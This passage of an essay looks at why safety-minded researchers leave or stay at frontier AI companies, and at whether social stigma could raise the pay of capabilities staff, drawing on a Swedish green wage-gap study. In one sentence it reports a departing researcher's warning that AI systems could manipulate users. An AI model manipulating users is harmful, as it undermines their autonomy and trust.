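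In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon and Kokotajlo. According to Huxiu's summary of the interviews, some left because they feared losing control of the technology, others because they objected to working with the military, and others because they thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried that people debating safety went straight from bias in present systems to human extinction and overlooked the economic disruption in between. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, later founded an organisation to audit AI companies so that they would not be assessing themselves. Jeff Wu worked on aligning superintelligence for part of his six years at OpenAI, then joined Anthropic and later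 left. He thought OpenAI played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic needed to believe that its competitors were evil.

Many of the eight had known about the danger when they joined, and some had joined because of it. In Huxiu's reading, what changed was how much they trusted the companies and their leaders. In the summary, none of them says they left because friends disapproved or because they expected to lose standing among effective altruists.

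Other departures in 2026 followed a similar pattern. David Robinson, who had led the transparency work within OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He complained of a culture in which staff rushed from one release to the next and had no time to consider fundamental changes. In February another researcher left OpenAI, warning that its technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet had the tools to understand (CNN, 2026).

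The reasons people give for resigning are imperfect evidence of why they left. People who resign publicly want their warnings taken seriously, so they have reason to emphasize the company's recklessness over the loss of their friends' respect. Kokotajlo and Coxon may not know themselves how much other people's opinions mattered. But outside pressure to leave would have had to compete with strong pressure to stay. One interviewee compared leaving a frontier company to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo remembered a researcher telling him that he was nobody now and asking who would protect him. Coxon thought people also stayed to cope with helplessness, because watching the next model being trained at least made them feel involved.

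Anthropic also has its own norms. Coxon described employees who called themselves ants and would readily move to duller, less prestigious work if the company's mission required it. Someone who spends 50 hours a week with these colleagues and an occasional evening with critics will probably care more about letting down the colleagues, and so would face a social penalty mainly for leaving the company.

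### Staying and explaining

Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning, and both kept their jobs. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies continue to build systems they think could cause human extinction because they face commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead. The two men do safety research, which the narrow rule does not prohibit. But their example shows that people at the same company can hold similar beliefs about the danger and reach different conclusions about whether to work there.

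The norm's best-documented effect is that people feel obliged to explain themselves. Carlsmith published a long account of his doubts as he moved to Anthropic, and one of Mechanize's founders defended himself at length on a forum whose support his company did not need. Neither gave up the job. But people seldom write like this about an ordinary change of job, so both must have expected readers to want an explanation, which is a sign of the normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition.

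An explanation can even make it easier to carry on. Coxon remarked that if everyone is polite enough, one person can tell another that they are about to push the world towards destruction, and the two can chat pleasantly until the video call ends. Both may feel that they have done their duty. Kokotajlo described a longer-lasting version, which he called moral debt. He had repeatedly heard people say that they would gather power and credibility now and use them to do good later. Because a rival is always close behind, they always have a reason to delay doing good.

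Many researchers do not hold the beliefs that would make them feel they owed anyone an explanation. In an 80,000 Hours interview that Qureshi introduces, a writer describes long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies. The researchers acknowledged the risks but were building AI anyway, for reasons that included optimism about what it would do for humanity and a belief that it was inevitable. Some feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" of people who fail to secure their position before AI takes over most work, and that fear is a strong reason to take the best-paid job on offer. Others hoped to build a worthy successor to humanity, and disapproval from people who fear extinction gives them little reason to stop.

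### What stigma could do to pay

A norm might also work without changing anyone's mind, by making capabilities staff more expensive. If people dislike working for a company that their friends despise, the company may have to pay them more to join, and would then be able to afford fewer researchers. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential, and usually illustrate it with dangerous or unpleasant jobs.

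Evidence on this comes from a study of environmental reputation in Sweden, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), which used official records of the whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. In an online survey, 300 people rated sectors from unsustainable to sustainable. Each person rated 30 of the 95 sectors, giving about 95 ratings per sector, and the top fifth of sectors counted as highly sustainable. The main analysis covers men because the army had tested their cognitive and other skills at enlistment, so the researchers could compare men of similar ability who did the same occupation in the same year but worked in different sectors. For example, an accountant in a green sector would be compared with an accountant in another sector.

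| Comparison | How much less the greener employers paid |
|---|---|
| Similar workers in the same occupation | About 8% |
| The same, only for occupations found in nearly every sector | About 13% |
| Workers who moved between green and other sectors | About 5% |
| Sectors compared by greenhouse gas emissions instead of ratings | About 6–7% |
| Companies with the best environmental ratings in their industry | About 4% |

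Krueger and colleagues checked whether green employers made up for lower pay with other advantages. Their workers did not have shorter hours, and their pay was still lower after more than ten years in the job. The gap was about the same for people who changed sectors around a mass layoff, when they did not choose the timing. A company's wages were also higher in years when it received bad publicity about its environmental, social or governance record. This result comes closest to showing an effect of stigma, because the company's reputation changed while its line of business presumably stayed much the same.

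The size of the estimate depends on the method. A 2021 draft by Krueger and colleagues put the main gap at about 10 per cent. The sector ratings also came from respondents with an average age of 27, most of them outside Sweden. They rated the sectors in 2021, up to 20 years after the workers had earned their wages. The similar result for greenhouse gas emissions makes these weaknesses in the ratings less of a worry.

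Some of the findings suggest that AI researchers would respond more strongly than the average Swede. A 2025 summary by Krueger and colleagues reports that the gap is larger among white-collar workers and people with high cognitive skills, and has widened over time. But the study measures what workers gave up, and does not show whether they did so for their own satisfaction or for other people's approval. The same ambiguity exists in AI safety. In the MATS survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People who enjoy alignment research that much would accept less money for it even if nobody objected to capabilities work.

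A preference also affects pay only if enough people share it. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of men who want coffee in the break room and women who want tea. If the two cost the employer the same, even a large difference in taste does not affect the gender pay gap. Similarly, stigma affects pay only if the companies need to hire people who feel it. Suppose that 10,000 people can do frontier research and that 2,000 of them would want an extra $100,000 a year to put up with their friends' disapproval. If the companies need 7,000 researchers, they can hire them all from the other 8,000 and pay nothing extra. If they need 9,000, they must attract 1,000 of the reluctant ones, and may have to raise everyone's salary to do it.

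Most AI engineers have never belonged to the AI safety community, so the companies can probably easily replace people who turn down ordinary posts because of the norm. A few exceptional researchers may be harder to replace, but the companies negotiate with them individually and can pay one of them more without raising everybody else's salary.

Frontier companies can also afford a pay premium that would hurt most employers. If Swedish workers earn 8 per cent less at green employers, other employers pay about 9 per cent more. That premium would add about $16,000 to a senior Open Philanthropy salary of $184,000, whereas Anthropic's $550,000 for mid-level engineers was $366,000 above that salary. The jobs are not strictly comparable, but a gap more than 20 times the premium must mostly come from something else, such as competition for scarce skills. If stigma added 8 per cent to the pay of 5,000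 such engineers, it would cost $220 million a year. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was seeking a stock market valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

The results for companies within one industry may carry over better. If a reputation for safety works like a good environmental rating, people who worry about AI will accept somewhat lower pay to work at the company they consider most responsible. Samin addressed capabilities researchers who would do the work at Anthropic but not at its rivals. Disapproval of the industry may move these researchers to Anthropic and make them cheaper to hire, without reducing the amount of capabilities work. That would help Anthropic compete with other frontier companies. Comparing pay offers that several companies made to the same candidates could show whether this happens, especially if some offers came just before a scandal and others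 just after.
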